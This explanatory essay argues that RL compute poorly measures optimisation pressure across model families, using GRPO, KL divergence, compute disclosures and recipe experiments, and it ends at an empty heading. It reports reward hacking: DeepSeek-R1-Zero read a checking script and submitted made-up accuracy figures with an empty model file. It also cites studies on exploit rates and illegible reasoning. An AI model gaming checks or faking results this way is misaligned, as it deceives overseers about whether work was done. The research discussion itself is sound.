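# Why RL compute is a poor measure of optimisation pressure across unrelated model families

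## What do RL compute and optimisation pressure mean?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its actions and updating it to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use RL as a late stage of training. A model's RL compute is the amount of processing that stage uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). Optimisation pressure is a looser term for how strongly training selects for behaviour that scores well on the reward in use. Researchers would often like to infer optimisation pressure from RL compute, because they could then much more easily use models from different developers to test whether more RL makes models cheat more or makes their written reasoning harder to follow.

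### How the training works

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on prompts paired with good answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format.

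In both of these stages, the training data contain the words the model should produce. In RL, the model instead writes its own responses and receives only a score for each. The policy is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the starting policy is the model at the start of the RL stage. A rollout, or episode, is one response (or one sequence of actions) that the policy produces and a scorer then grades.

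*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and its loop is a good one to learn from:

1. The current policy writes a group of rollouts for each prompt in a batch.
2. A scorer gives every rollout a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's group-relative advantage.
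4. An update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go.
5. The updated policy starts again at the first step.

If one rollout in a group of four passes (reward 1) and the others fail (reward 0), the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The passing rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58. If all four pass, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the policy, although generating the answers took just as much compute. In the *DeepSeekMath* run, the policy generated 64 rollouts per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

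### Proxy reward and true reward

The scorer in step 2 is usually a verifier or a reward model. A verifier is a program that checks a response, for example by running tests on code or comparing a final answer with a stored one. A reward model is a second model, typically trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, that outputs a number for how good a response is.

RL training maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality that the developer cares about. In ordinary training, developers cannot measure the true reward directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score served as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those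 labels. This let them optimise a policy against a proxy while also measuring its gold score. At first both scores rose. Past some point the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, which is called overoptimisation.

Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended work. Thaman (2026) describes a clear case from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a suite of multi-step tasks for models with access to software tools. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with RL directly from the base model, had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check the submission, found that the script never opened the model file, and handed in plausible made-up figures with an empty file. The submission passed every automated check, which shows that a verifier can be exact about what it checks and still be only a proxy for the intended work.

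### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The standard measure of the gap between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy P and a starting policy Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, yes and no. The starting policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy answers yes with probability 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats (0.53 bits). If training had changed nothing, both ratios would be 1, so both logarithms and the divergence would be 0. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51 nats, so KL is not a true distance, though people in the field still call it one. Lambert writes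 of "optimization distance" and of a "KL budget" that a training run uses up, and many recipes subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

### The claim under test

A model family is a set of models that share pretraining data, architecture and training lineage, such as Qwen, Llama or OLMo. The claim is that if families A and B are each trained with an amount C of RL compute, they are under equal optimisation pressure.

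Lambert gives 147,000 GPU-hours for the RL training of DeepSeek R1, about 5% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain the underlying model. The RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or roughly 134,000 GPU-hours. Ignoring any difference between the chips, if RL compute measured optimisation pressure, these two models would have come under almost the same pressure, even though one has 671 billion parameters and the other 32 billion, and two organisations trained them from different starting points with different recipes.

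A weaker version of the claim, which may be all that most people have in mind, is that whichever family has more RL compute has been under more optimisation pressure. That would be enough to order models along a horizontal axis, which studies of RL's side effects often lack.

Thaman ran 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek through the benchmark and found that the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. The paper orders each developer's models from "production-aligned" to "RL-reasoning-leaning", and the exploit rate rises along that order. At OpenAI, it rises from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3. The pattern is suggestive, but the ordering has no units, rests on a judgement about mostly secret pipelines, and can't place o1 relative to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Thaman calls the evidence from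 developers other than DeepSeek correlational and puts more weight on a pair of DeepSeek models with the same pretraining. An RL compute figure for each of the 13 models would seem to put them all on one scale.

Work on the legibility of reasoning has the same gap. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compares the chains of thought of 14 models, meaning the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often drifted into nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters, while Claude models stayed more readable. The R1 result may be fragile, because *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, which re-ran the study's code through a different hosting provider, drew reports that the result was hard to reproduce. An obvious next step would be to plot illegibility against the amount of RL each model has had.

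People already make such plots within one developer's line of models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) does so for two of the company's own RL runs. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that RL compute must typically grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in compute used when answering. Extending the RL compute axis to other model families looks like a small step, and it is tempting because outsiders have little other information. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that the proprietary recipes behind frontier models make it impossible to isolate the effects of reward optimisation, and a single compute figure seems to avoid that problem.

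There are early signs that RL compute is a poor measure of optimisation pressure across unrelated model families. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models trained under identical conditions varied substantially in their propensity to hack rewards. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that RL's effect on the monitorability of reasoning depends strongly on the training data.

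### Effort, change and selection

Part of the trouble is that "pressure" covers at least three quantities.

RL compute measures only the developer's effort, such as processor time, electricity, and rollouts generated and scored. It doesn't include all the effort that goes into raising a score, since a developer can also do that without changing the model's parameters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers selection among candidate responses and revision of the prompt alongside training. Someone who samples 64 answers and returns the one with the highest score has selected quite strongly for reward without using any RL compute.

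Change is how far the policy has moved from its starting point, usually measured by KL divergence. But a policy can move without getting better at the task. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy are orthogonal to the reward, so they increase the KL without affecting the proxy or gold score. Conversely, a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

Selection is how far training has shifted probability towards responses that the reward favours. Formal work tends to use "pressure" in a similar sense. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats strong optimisation pressure as the limit in which probability concentrates on the region where the proxy scores highest. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give an explicit formula in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their two set-ups, they add a bonus for randomness to the reward, with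 weight α, and compute the best policy for the combined objective. They define optimisation pressure as e^(−α), which rises from near 0, when the bonus dominates, towards 1, when only the reward counts. The policy's expected return on the reward rises with it. The formula doesn't include hardware or running time, so a larger maze takes more computation to solve than a small one at the same pressure.

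An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Two models from different families each get 1,000 GPU-hours of RL on the same type of chip, with the same verifier, which checks only whether the answer is correct. The table gives the probability of each kind of response before and after RL.

| Response | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
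| Short and correct | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Long and correct | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The two models are level on effort, but Model A changed much more. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.48 nats, compared with 0.18 for Model B. Model B is well ahead on selection, because its pass rate rose from 40% to 70% while Model A's rose only from 90% to 92%. Almost all of Model A's change was a shift towards long answers, which the verifier neither rewarded nor penalised. If Model A had kept its even balance of short and long answers, the same gain in pass rate would have required a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats.

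The group-relative advantage explains some of this. Suppose that each group has eight rollouts and that all prompts are equally hard. At the start of training, all eight rollouts pass in about 43% of Model A's groups (0.9 to the eighth power), so those groups provide no training signal. For Model B, the rollouts all pass or all fail in fewer than 2% of groups. Both models use the same amount of processor time, but much more of Model B's goes to rollouts it can learn from.

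Which model was under more pressure depends on which of the three meanings is intended, and for change or selection, we could not have determined the answer from the compute figure. The weaker version of the claim also fails. If Model A had used one more GPU-hour, its column in the table would hardly change, but it would have more RL compute than the other model and much less selection.

RL compute is still useful for comparing checkpoints within a single run. The starting policy, the recipe and usually the reward stay fixed, so a later checkpoint has had more updates against the same reward than an earlier one. Gao and colleagues found that KL from the starting policy rose monotonically over their RL runs. Whether the reward stayed fixed does need checking, because *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative form of GRPO that repeatedly retrains the reward model as the policy improves. Even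 with a fixed reward, compute gives the order of the checkpoints but not how far apart they are. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps made it about four times as large.

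## What does a reported figure for RL compute count?

The comparison above between DeepSeek R1, at 147,000 GPU-hours, and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, at 134,000, depends on whether R1-Zero's training counts towards R1. DeepSeek's total includes 101,000 hours for the separate model R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data, and 41,000 for R1 itself. DeepSeek trained R1 from the base model, not from R1-Zero, but used some of R1-Zero's outputs as training data. The two models are nearly tied if R1-Zero's run is included, but Olmo had more than three times as much RL compute if it isn't. Both ways of counting are defensible, and readers can't tell from the total alone which one was used.

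### Generating, scoring and training

The GRPO loop uses compute to generate rollouts, score them and update the policy. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, made up of the same 2 plus about 4 to work out how each parameter should change. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes a reasoning model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active.

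In a hypothetical RL run on a model of that size, the trainer learns from a million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. The total compute depends on how far down this table one counts.

| Running total | FLOP per active parameter, per trained token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training pass only | 6 | 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| Plus generating the rollouts used in training | 8 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| Plus generating discarded rollouts (60% of all rollouts) | up to 11 | up to 3.9 × 10²¹ |
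| Plus one reading of each used rollout by a judge model of the same size | up to 13 | up to 4.6 × 10²¹ |

The discard rate comes from a real run in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), which reports RL on open models with coding tasks. In that run, more rollouts were started than the trainer needed, and the unfinished and failed ones were discarded as soon as a batch was full. Many of the discarded rollouts had stopped well short of full length, so the third row is an upper estimate. Recipes also discard finished rollouts that would yield no gradient.

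The figure in the last row can be close to zero or much larger, depending on how responses are scored. A program that compares a final answer with a stored one uses almost no FLOP. Microsoft AI used programs for some tasks and AI judges for others. To grade instruction-following, it averaged several judgments of each response, so scoring there would take more compute than the single reading counted in the table.

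The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, which matters for MAI-Thinking-1, whose rollouts could run to 128,000 tokens. The rule also leaves out the compute for a KL penalty, if the recipe has one. The penalty usually requires the starting policy to process each rollout too, for roughly another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used no such penalty and noted that several large training runs had also dropped it.

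Some of the computation happens outside the RL loop. Microsoft AI had models of four ability levels attempt each science and mathematics problem several times to sort the problems by difficulty. This could involve a lot of generation, and it shaped what the policy later learned from, but a figure for the RL run alone would not include it.

Coding tasks also require computation that the model's FLOP count leaves out. Each rollout needs a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model can edit files and run tests, and which runs mostly on CPUs. The model's FLOP count doesn't change while a test suite runs, but GPU-hours keep adding up if a GPU is waiting for the result. When Chen and colleagues tried 960 rollouts at once, they exceeded the limits on their sandbox account, and some sandboxes took an hour to start.

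### Where RL starts and stops

It isn't always clear which training belongs to the RL stage. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, builds its Composer models by further training existing models. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining followed by RL, so only part of the compute spent after the original model was RL compute.

Some updates within an RL run don't come from the reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method for correcting local mistakes, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, then trained the model, without the hint, towards the token probabilities it had produced with the hint. A GPU-hour total for RL would presumably include this training, but it's hard to call it pressure from the reward because the signal comes from the hint.

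To build MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI first trained three specialist models with RL: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them into one model by supervised fine-tuning on their outputs, and finished with a stage of what it calls lightweight RL. Some of the earlier runs had collapsed because small numerical differences between the generating and training software built up. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, since the damage could begin many steps before the collapse was visible. Microsoft AI instead collected about a million reasoning traces from a failed run, fine-tuned a fresh model on them, and resumed RL from there.

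Such a model has at least three reasonable totals for RL compute: the final stage alone, the final stage plus the specialists' runs, or both of those plus the runs that collapsed. The first is clearly too small for most purposes, because the specialists' RL affected the final model through its fine-tuning data. The third includes some compute that may have had no lasting effect on the final model.

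A compute figure for the final run also leaves out the experiments that a developer ran to choose the recipe. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. These shares cover pretraining as well as RL, and they measure spending rather than FLOP, so they can't be applied directly to RL. Still, the pattern was similar in Khatri and colleagues' study, where the largest run took 100,000 of the more than 400,000 GPU-hours used. A developer who tries 50 recipes and keeps the one with the highest score is also selecting for score, and the final run's compute doesn't reflect that selection.

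### Converting GPU-hours into FLOP

Suppose that two developers agree on what to include. They may still report different units, and the conversion between them needs a number that outsiders rarely have:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into the model's calculations. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL. Utilisation is lower in RL because so much of RL is generation. The model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory at each step, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. When the model is trained on a rollout, the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process its tokens together.

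The choice of unit therefore changes which part of RL appears to use the most compute. By the rule of thumb, training accounts for three quarters of the FLOP (6 out of 8) if the trainer uses every rollout. But in Microsoft AI's largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips (84%) generated rollouts, and the other 768 did the training.

GPUs also sit idle for part of a run. In Chen and colleagues' four case studies, the training GPUs spent between 30% and 74% of the time waiting for rollouts. In the run with a 30% wait, the training GPUs reached 10.5% utilisation. These were fairly small experiments with open-source software, and a large developer with a well-tuned system may do better, but the results suggest that the 5–20% range is realistic.

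The estimate of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL compute depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. Khatri and colleagues report that its RL training took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. Running at peak throughout would come to 3.56 × 10²³ FLOP. Denain and Wu's main text gives 5–20% utilisation for RL, which puts the total between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.1 × 10²² FLOP. Their appendix contradicts this and gives 1–10%, which puts the total between 3.6 × 10²¹ and 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. Across both ranges, the highest estimate is about 20 times the lowest.

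The same problem affects R1-Zero's RL compute as a share of pretraining, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75%. That percentage is consistent with a ratio of GPU-hours, since it implies about 2.7 million hours of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1-Zero, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Measured in FLOP, R1-Zero's RL was between 0.6% and 2.4% of pretraining, assuming 5–20% utilisation. The share is lower in FLOP because a chip does less arithmetic in an hour of RL than in an hour of pretraining.

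A GPU-hour also represents more computation on a faster chip. Khatri and colleagues' largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, the same headline figure as R1-Zero's, but it used Nvidia's newer GB200, for which Microsoft AI uses a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At equal utilisation, it performed about two and a half times as many FLOP as R1-Zero's run. The policy it trained had 8 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1-Zero.

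A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. An H800's peak is higher in an 8-bit format than in a 16-bit one, and some of Chen and colleagues' runs used 8 bits for generation and 16 for training. Microsoft AI calculates utilisation by dividing by the 16-bit peak, even though its pretraining mixed several formats, and its count leaves out calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. Two developers could therefore report the same utilisation but have calculated it differently.

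To estimate a company's total spending, Denain and Wu reasonably treat utilisation as roughly the same for every model in a given period. That assumption isn't safe for comparing model families, because utilisation depends on the model, the tasks and the software, and an error that applies to one family may not apply to the other. Such errors could easily reverse a twofold or threefold gap in RL compute, though not a thousandfold one.

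### What developers have disclosed

Public figures are scarce, and they come in units that don't fit together. This table is a partial list.

| Model | Disclosure | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 hours on H800 chips; 3.75% of pretraining | GPU-hours | Khatri and colleagues |
| OpenAI, o1 to o3 | More than a tenfold increase | Ratio | Khatri and colleagues |
| xAI, Grok 3 to Grok 4 | "A similar leap" | Ratio | Khatri and colleagues |
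| ScaleRL 8B (a research run) | 100,000 hours on GB200 chips | GPU-hours | Khatri and colleagues |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 200 GPUs for four weeks | GPUs and time | Allen Institute for AI |
| Cursor, Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 | RL scaled up 20-fold; post-training compute greater than pretraining compute | Ratio | Cursor |
| Cursor, Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 | 25 times more synthetic tasks | Number of tasks | Cursor |
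| MAI-Thinking-1 | 4,864 GB300 chips in the largest RL job | Number of chips | Microsoft AI |

The ratios are informative within one developer's line of models, but they can't be used to compare models from different developers. If o3 had ten times the RL compute of o1, and Grok 4 had ten times that of Grok 3, it would still be unclear whether o3 or Grok 4 had more, because neither starting amount is given.

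Figures given as a share of pretraining compute have a similar weakness, because the share depends as much on the pretraining as on the RL. An RL run of 10²³ FLOP would be about 3% of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, but 100% of the pretraining compute of a model pretrained with 10²³ FLOP. The Composer 1.5 entry comes from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), which states that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. Cursor didn't name the base model, so this share, though far larger than R1-Zero's 3.75%, doesn't establish that Composer 1.5 used more RL compute. "Post-training" is also a broader term than RL, as it normally includes supervised fine-tuning.

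Microsoft AI's chip count has to be multiplied by a running time to give an amount of compute. The count still gives a sense of scale, because 4,864 chips would complete R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours in less than 21 hours, and they are newer and faster than R1-Zero's chips. Composer 2.5's 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks, which Cursor generated artificially, could correspond to almost any change in compute, depending on how many rollouts each task received and how long they were.

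The table includes no 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Denain and Wu write that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, and they could study MiniMax and Z.ai only because both had just published financial documents to list on the stock exchange. Those documents gave total research spending but no figure specific to RL.

Even when a developer publishes a curve, it may lack a usable scale. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 plots accuracy on a mathematics exam against RL compute, and Ord's estimate of a 10,000-fold requirement rests largely on the slope of that plot. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the chart has only a few data points and no numbers on its compute axis, and advises treating the estimate with caution. The chart shows that accuracy rose as OpenAI added RL compute to o1, but readers can't use it to compare the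 amount of compute with that used for R1-Zero or any other model.

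## Why do different training recipes get different results from the same compute?

Two developers could settle all of these accounting questions, report the same RL compute, and still get very different results. The clearest evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, whose 100,000-GPU-hour run appears in the table above. In most of their experiments, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems and varied only the recipe.

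### The ScaleRL experiments

The problems came from Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and a program checked each final answer. Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 of the problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the share of correct attempts was its pass rate. They then fitted a curve to show how the pass rate grew with compute:

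R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate before RL, and R_C is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute. The fit supplies the other three quantities:

- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how sharply the curve rises around C_mid. At twice C_mid, a model has made 67% of its eventual gain if B is 1, and 80% if B is 2.

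This equation gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Khatri and colleagues state it for a "fixed model and training data". R_0, A, B and C_mid can all change with a different model or dataset, so the equation can't be used to convert one family's compute into another's.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" first compared individual design choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. It combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid those choices one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Three identical ScaleRL runs gave performance ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the paper allows a margin of error of 0.02 on any ceiling.

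### What raises the ceiling and what speeds up the climb

One of the largest effects came from reducing a numerical mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model. The same kind of mismatch had made some of Microsoft AI's runs collapse. For each token, the loss function (the formula that turns rewards into an update) divides the trainer's probability by the generator's. The two programs round differently, so this ratio can be wrong even when their parameters are identical. Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer in 32-bit precision in both programs, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The final layer does only a small part of the model's arithmetic, so the change required little extra compute.

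The choice of loss function also changed the ceiling. GRPO and a variant called DAPO ignore a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update. A newer loss, CISPO, limits the token's weight but still lets the model learn from it. Another, GSPO, calculates one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. In the short runs, both newer losses had clearly higher ceilings than DAPO. DAPO's ceiling also depended on the exact value of its upper clipping limit, whereas CISPO gave nearly the same results at three different limits.

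Changing the schedule mostly affected speed. In the older schedule, the system generates a batch of rollouts, trains on it in several updates, then generates the next batch. In a streaming schedule called PipelineRL, the generators run continuously and switch to the new parameters as soon as an update is ready, even partway through a rollout. The ceilings were similar, but PipelineRL approached its ceiling faster. (The paper's main text treats the difference as one of efficiency, while an appendix describes it as a change in the ceiling too.) Khatri and colleagues attribute the speed-up to less idle time, so some of PipelineRL's advantage would have disappeared if they had measured compute in FLOP.

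The 16,000-hour runs suggest that these choices don't have fixed effects that one could use to adjust a compute figure for the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues undid any single choice in the full ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling stayed within the margin of error. Going back from CISPO to DAPO mainly lowered B, from 2.01 to 1.77, although the choice between them had made a large difference in the short runs. The 32-bit fix made little difference to the 8B model either, though it still helped a larger one.

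The ceilings from the short runs are also less certain than those from the long runs. The baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its rollouts exceeded the length limit. Its ceiling is extrapolated from the curve, and the actual run would probably never have reached it.

### Published recipes on the same model

Khatri and colleagues also tested versions of four published recipes on the 8B model. One follows DeepSeek's use of GRPO, and another follows *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the DAPO loss. The other two come from Mistral's Magistral model and MiniMax-M1.

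| Recipe | Loss | Schedule | 32-bit final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GRPO | Alternating | No |
| DAPO | DAPO | Alternating | No |
| Magistral | DAPO | Streaming | No |
| MiniMax | CISPO | Alternating | Yes |
| ScaleRL | CISPO | Streaming | Yes |

ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling of the five recipes, at 0.61. The DeepSeek recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, again because too many rollouts exceeded the length limit. Khatri and colleagues single out two recipes as stable, ScaleRL and MiniMax. Longer runs of both closely followed the curves fitted to the earlier part of training.

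All five runs had the same starting policy, data and verifier, so the pass rate is a fair measure of how strongly each had selected for the reward. That strength differed between runs even at equal compute. These results don't rank the companies' own models, which had different training data and, in DeepSeek's case, were much larger. The runs also didn't reproduce the original recipes exactly. For example, DAPO replaces uninformative problems with new ones until the batch is full, but Khatri and colleagues used a larger batch instead because replacement was slow on their system.

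### When the ranking depends on the budget

A recipe with a higher ceiling can be behind for most of a run. Khatri and colleagues trained the 8B model with ScaleRL at two batch sizes, 768 and 2,048 rollouts per update. With the larger batch, the model gets fewer updates from the same number of rollouts, but each update averages over more of them and is less noisy. The fitted values were:

- Batch of 768: A = 0.610, B = 1.92, C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours
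- Batch of 2,048: A = 0.645, B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours

The paper doesn't state R_0, so the pass rates below assume a value of 0.30.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 40,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

To check the first row for the smaller batch, we can divide 2,542 by 4,000 to get 0.636 and raise that to the power 1.92 to get 0.419. The model has made 1/(1 + 0.419), or 70%, of its eventual gain of 0.31, which puts it at 0.52.

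The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours. They would cross at about 45,000 if R_0 were 0.20 instead, or at about 30,000 if it were 0.40. The runs with the smaller batch lasted about 16,000 GPU-hours, so the later figures in that column are extrapolations, but the curve is nearly flat by then.

The smaller batch is ahead at 16,000 GPU-hours, but the larger one is ahead at 100,000. More compute doesn't guarantee more selection. The model needs about 15,000 GPU-hours to reach a pass rate of 0.52 with the larger batch, but only 4,000 with the smaller one. Measured by RL compute, the larger-batch run was under almost four times as much pressure, even though both runs reached the same pass rate with the same model, data and verifier.

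Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found similar crossings on three other models, two from the Qwen family and one from Llama, in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They measured compute as the total number of rollouts:

C = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates.

In the *IsoCompute Playbook* runs with 32 problems per batch, small groups of rollouts brought quick early gains but levelled off sooner, and larger groups overtook them as compute increased. Increasing the group size from 512 to as many as 2,048 brought no further improvement. Khatri and colleagues had found that group size hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 rollouts per problem and kept the total batch fixed. In the *IsoCompute Playbook* runs, the total batch grew with group size, which may explain part of the difference.

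The best recipe also depended on how hard the problems were for the model. Cheng, Xie and colleagues sorted problems by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them before RL. On problems it solved 30–60% of the time, training worked best with a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness. On problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, these terms made training unstable. A recipe that works well for one model family could therefore work badly for another on the same dataset, if the second family solves the problems much less often.

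### Larger models

Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters per token. Its fitted ceiling was 0.710, and it passed the 8B model's performance with about a sixth of the RL compute. Because Scout uses about twice as many FLOP per token as the 8B model, it would have needed only about a thirteenth as many RL tokens at equal utilisation.

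Equal RL compute would thus put the two models at very different points on their curves. Size may not be the only reason, since the models also differ in architecture and differed in ability before RL began. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess and found that a model's loss after pretraining predicted its performance at a given amount of RL compute. Larger models usually reach a lower pretraining loss, so a lower loss could explain some of Scout's advantage.

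A better recipe can outweigh a difference in model size. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links early plateaus to a fall in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. As RL makes successful answers more likely, the model samples them more often and tries fewer alternatives. The paper's method leaves some above-average rollouts out of the update when entropy falls too low, and some below-average ones when it rises too high. With this method, performance kept improving for up to four times as long before levelling off, and a 4B model outperformed an 8B baseline.

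### How far the fitted curves can be trusted

In Khatri and colleagues' longest run, the sigmoid fitted to the 8B model's results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours stayed close to the curve. Fitted to the same range, a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0, which looks impossible. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same general sigmoid shape, with performance rising sharply at a budget of about 2.4 billion training tokens and levelling off between 4.8 and 9.6 billion.

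Ceilings are harder to estimate from shorter runs, because performance may not have begun to level off. For this reason, Shen and colleagues gave up estimating ceilings for most of their chess models. They fitted a log-linear curve instead, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to performance.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the log-linear and sigmoid curves directly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base twice with the same algorithm, once on mathematics problems alone and once on mathematics and coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the mixed run flattened out on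 several benchmarks and on average, as the sigmoid had predicted.

Some of the fitted ceilings in that study were implausible. For the mathematics-only run, the sigmoid's ceiling on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 1.000, the highest value the fit allowed. For the mixed run on a coding benchmark, the same scores gave a ceiling of 0.485 when compute was measured in GPU-hours but 0.380 when it was measured in training steps.

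These results don't contradict Khatri and colleagues' longest runs, which lasted more than 7,000 steps and which they tested on problems similar to the training problems. But the results make it unsafe to fit a sigmoid to a few hundred steps of another family's training and treat the fitted ceiling, A, as that family's limit. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that removing the last 30% of its data lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6%, yet it sensibly treats such fits as a supplement to long runs, not a replacement. The argument about compute doesn't depend on the curve's exact shape, since recipes can differ in measured pass rate at the same compute whichever curve one fits.

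### Rollouts that carry no signal

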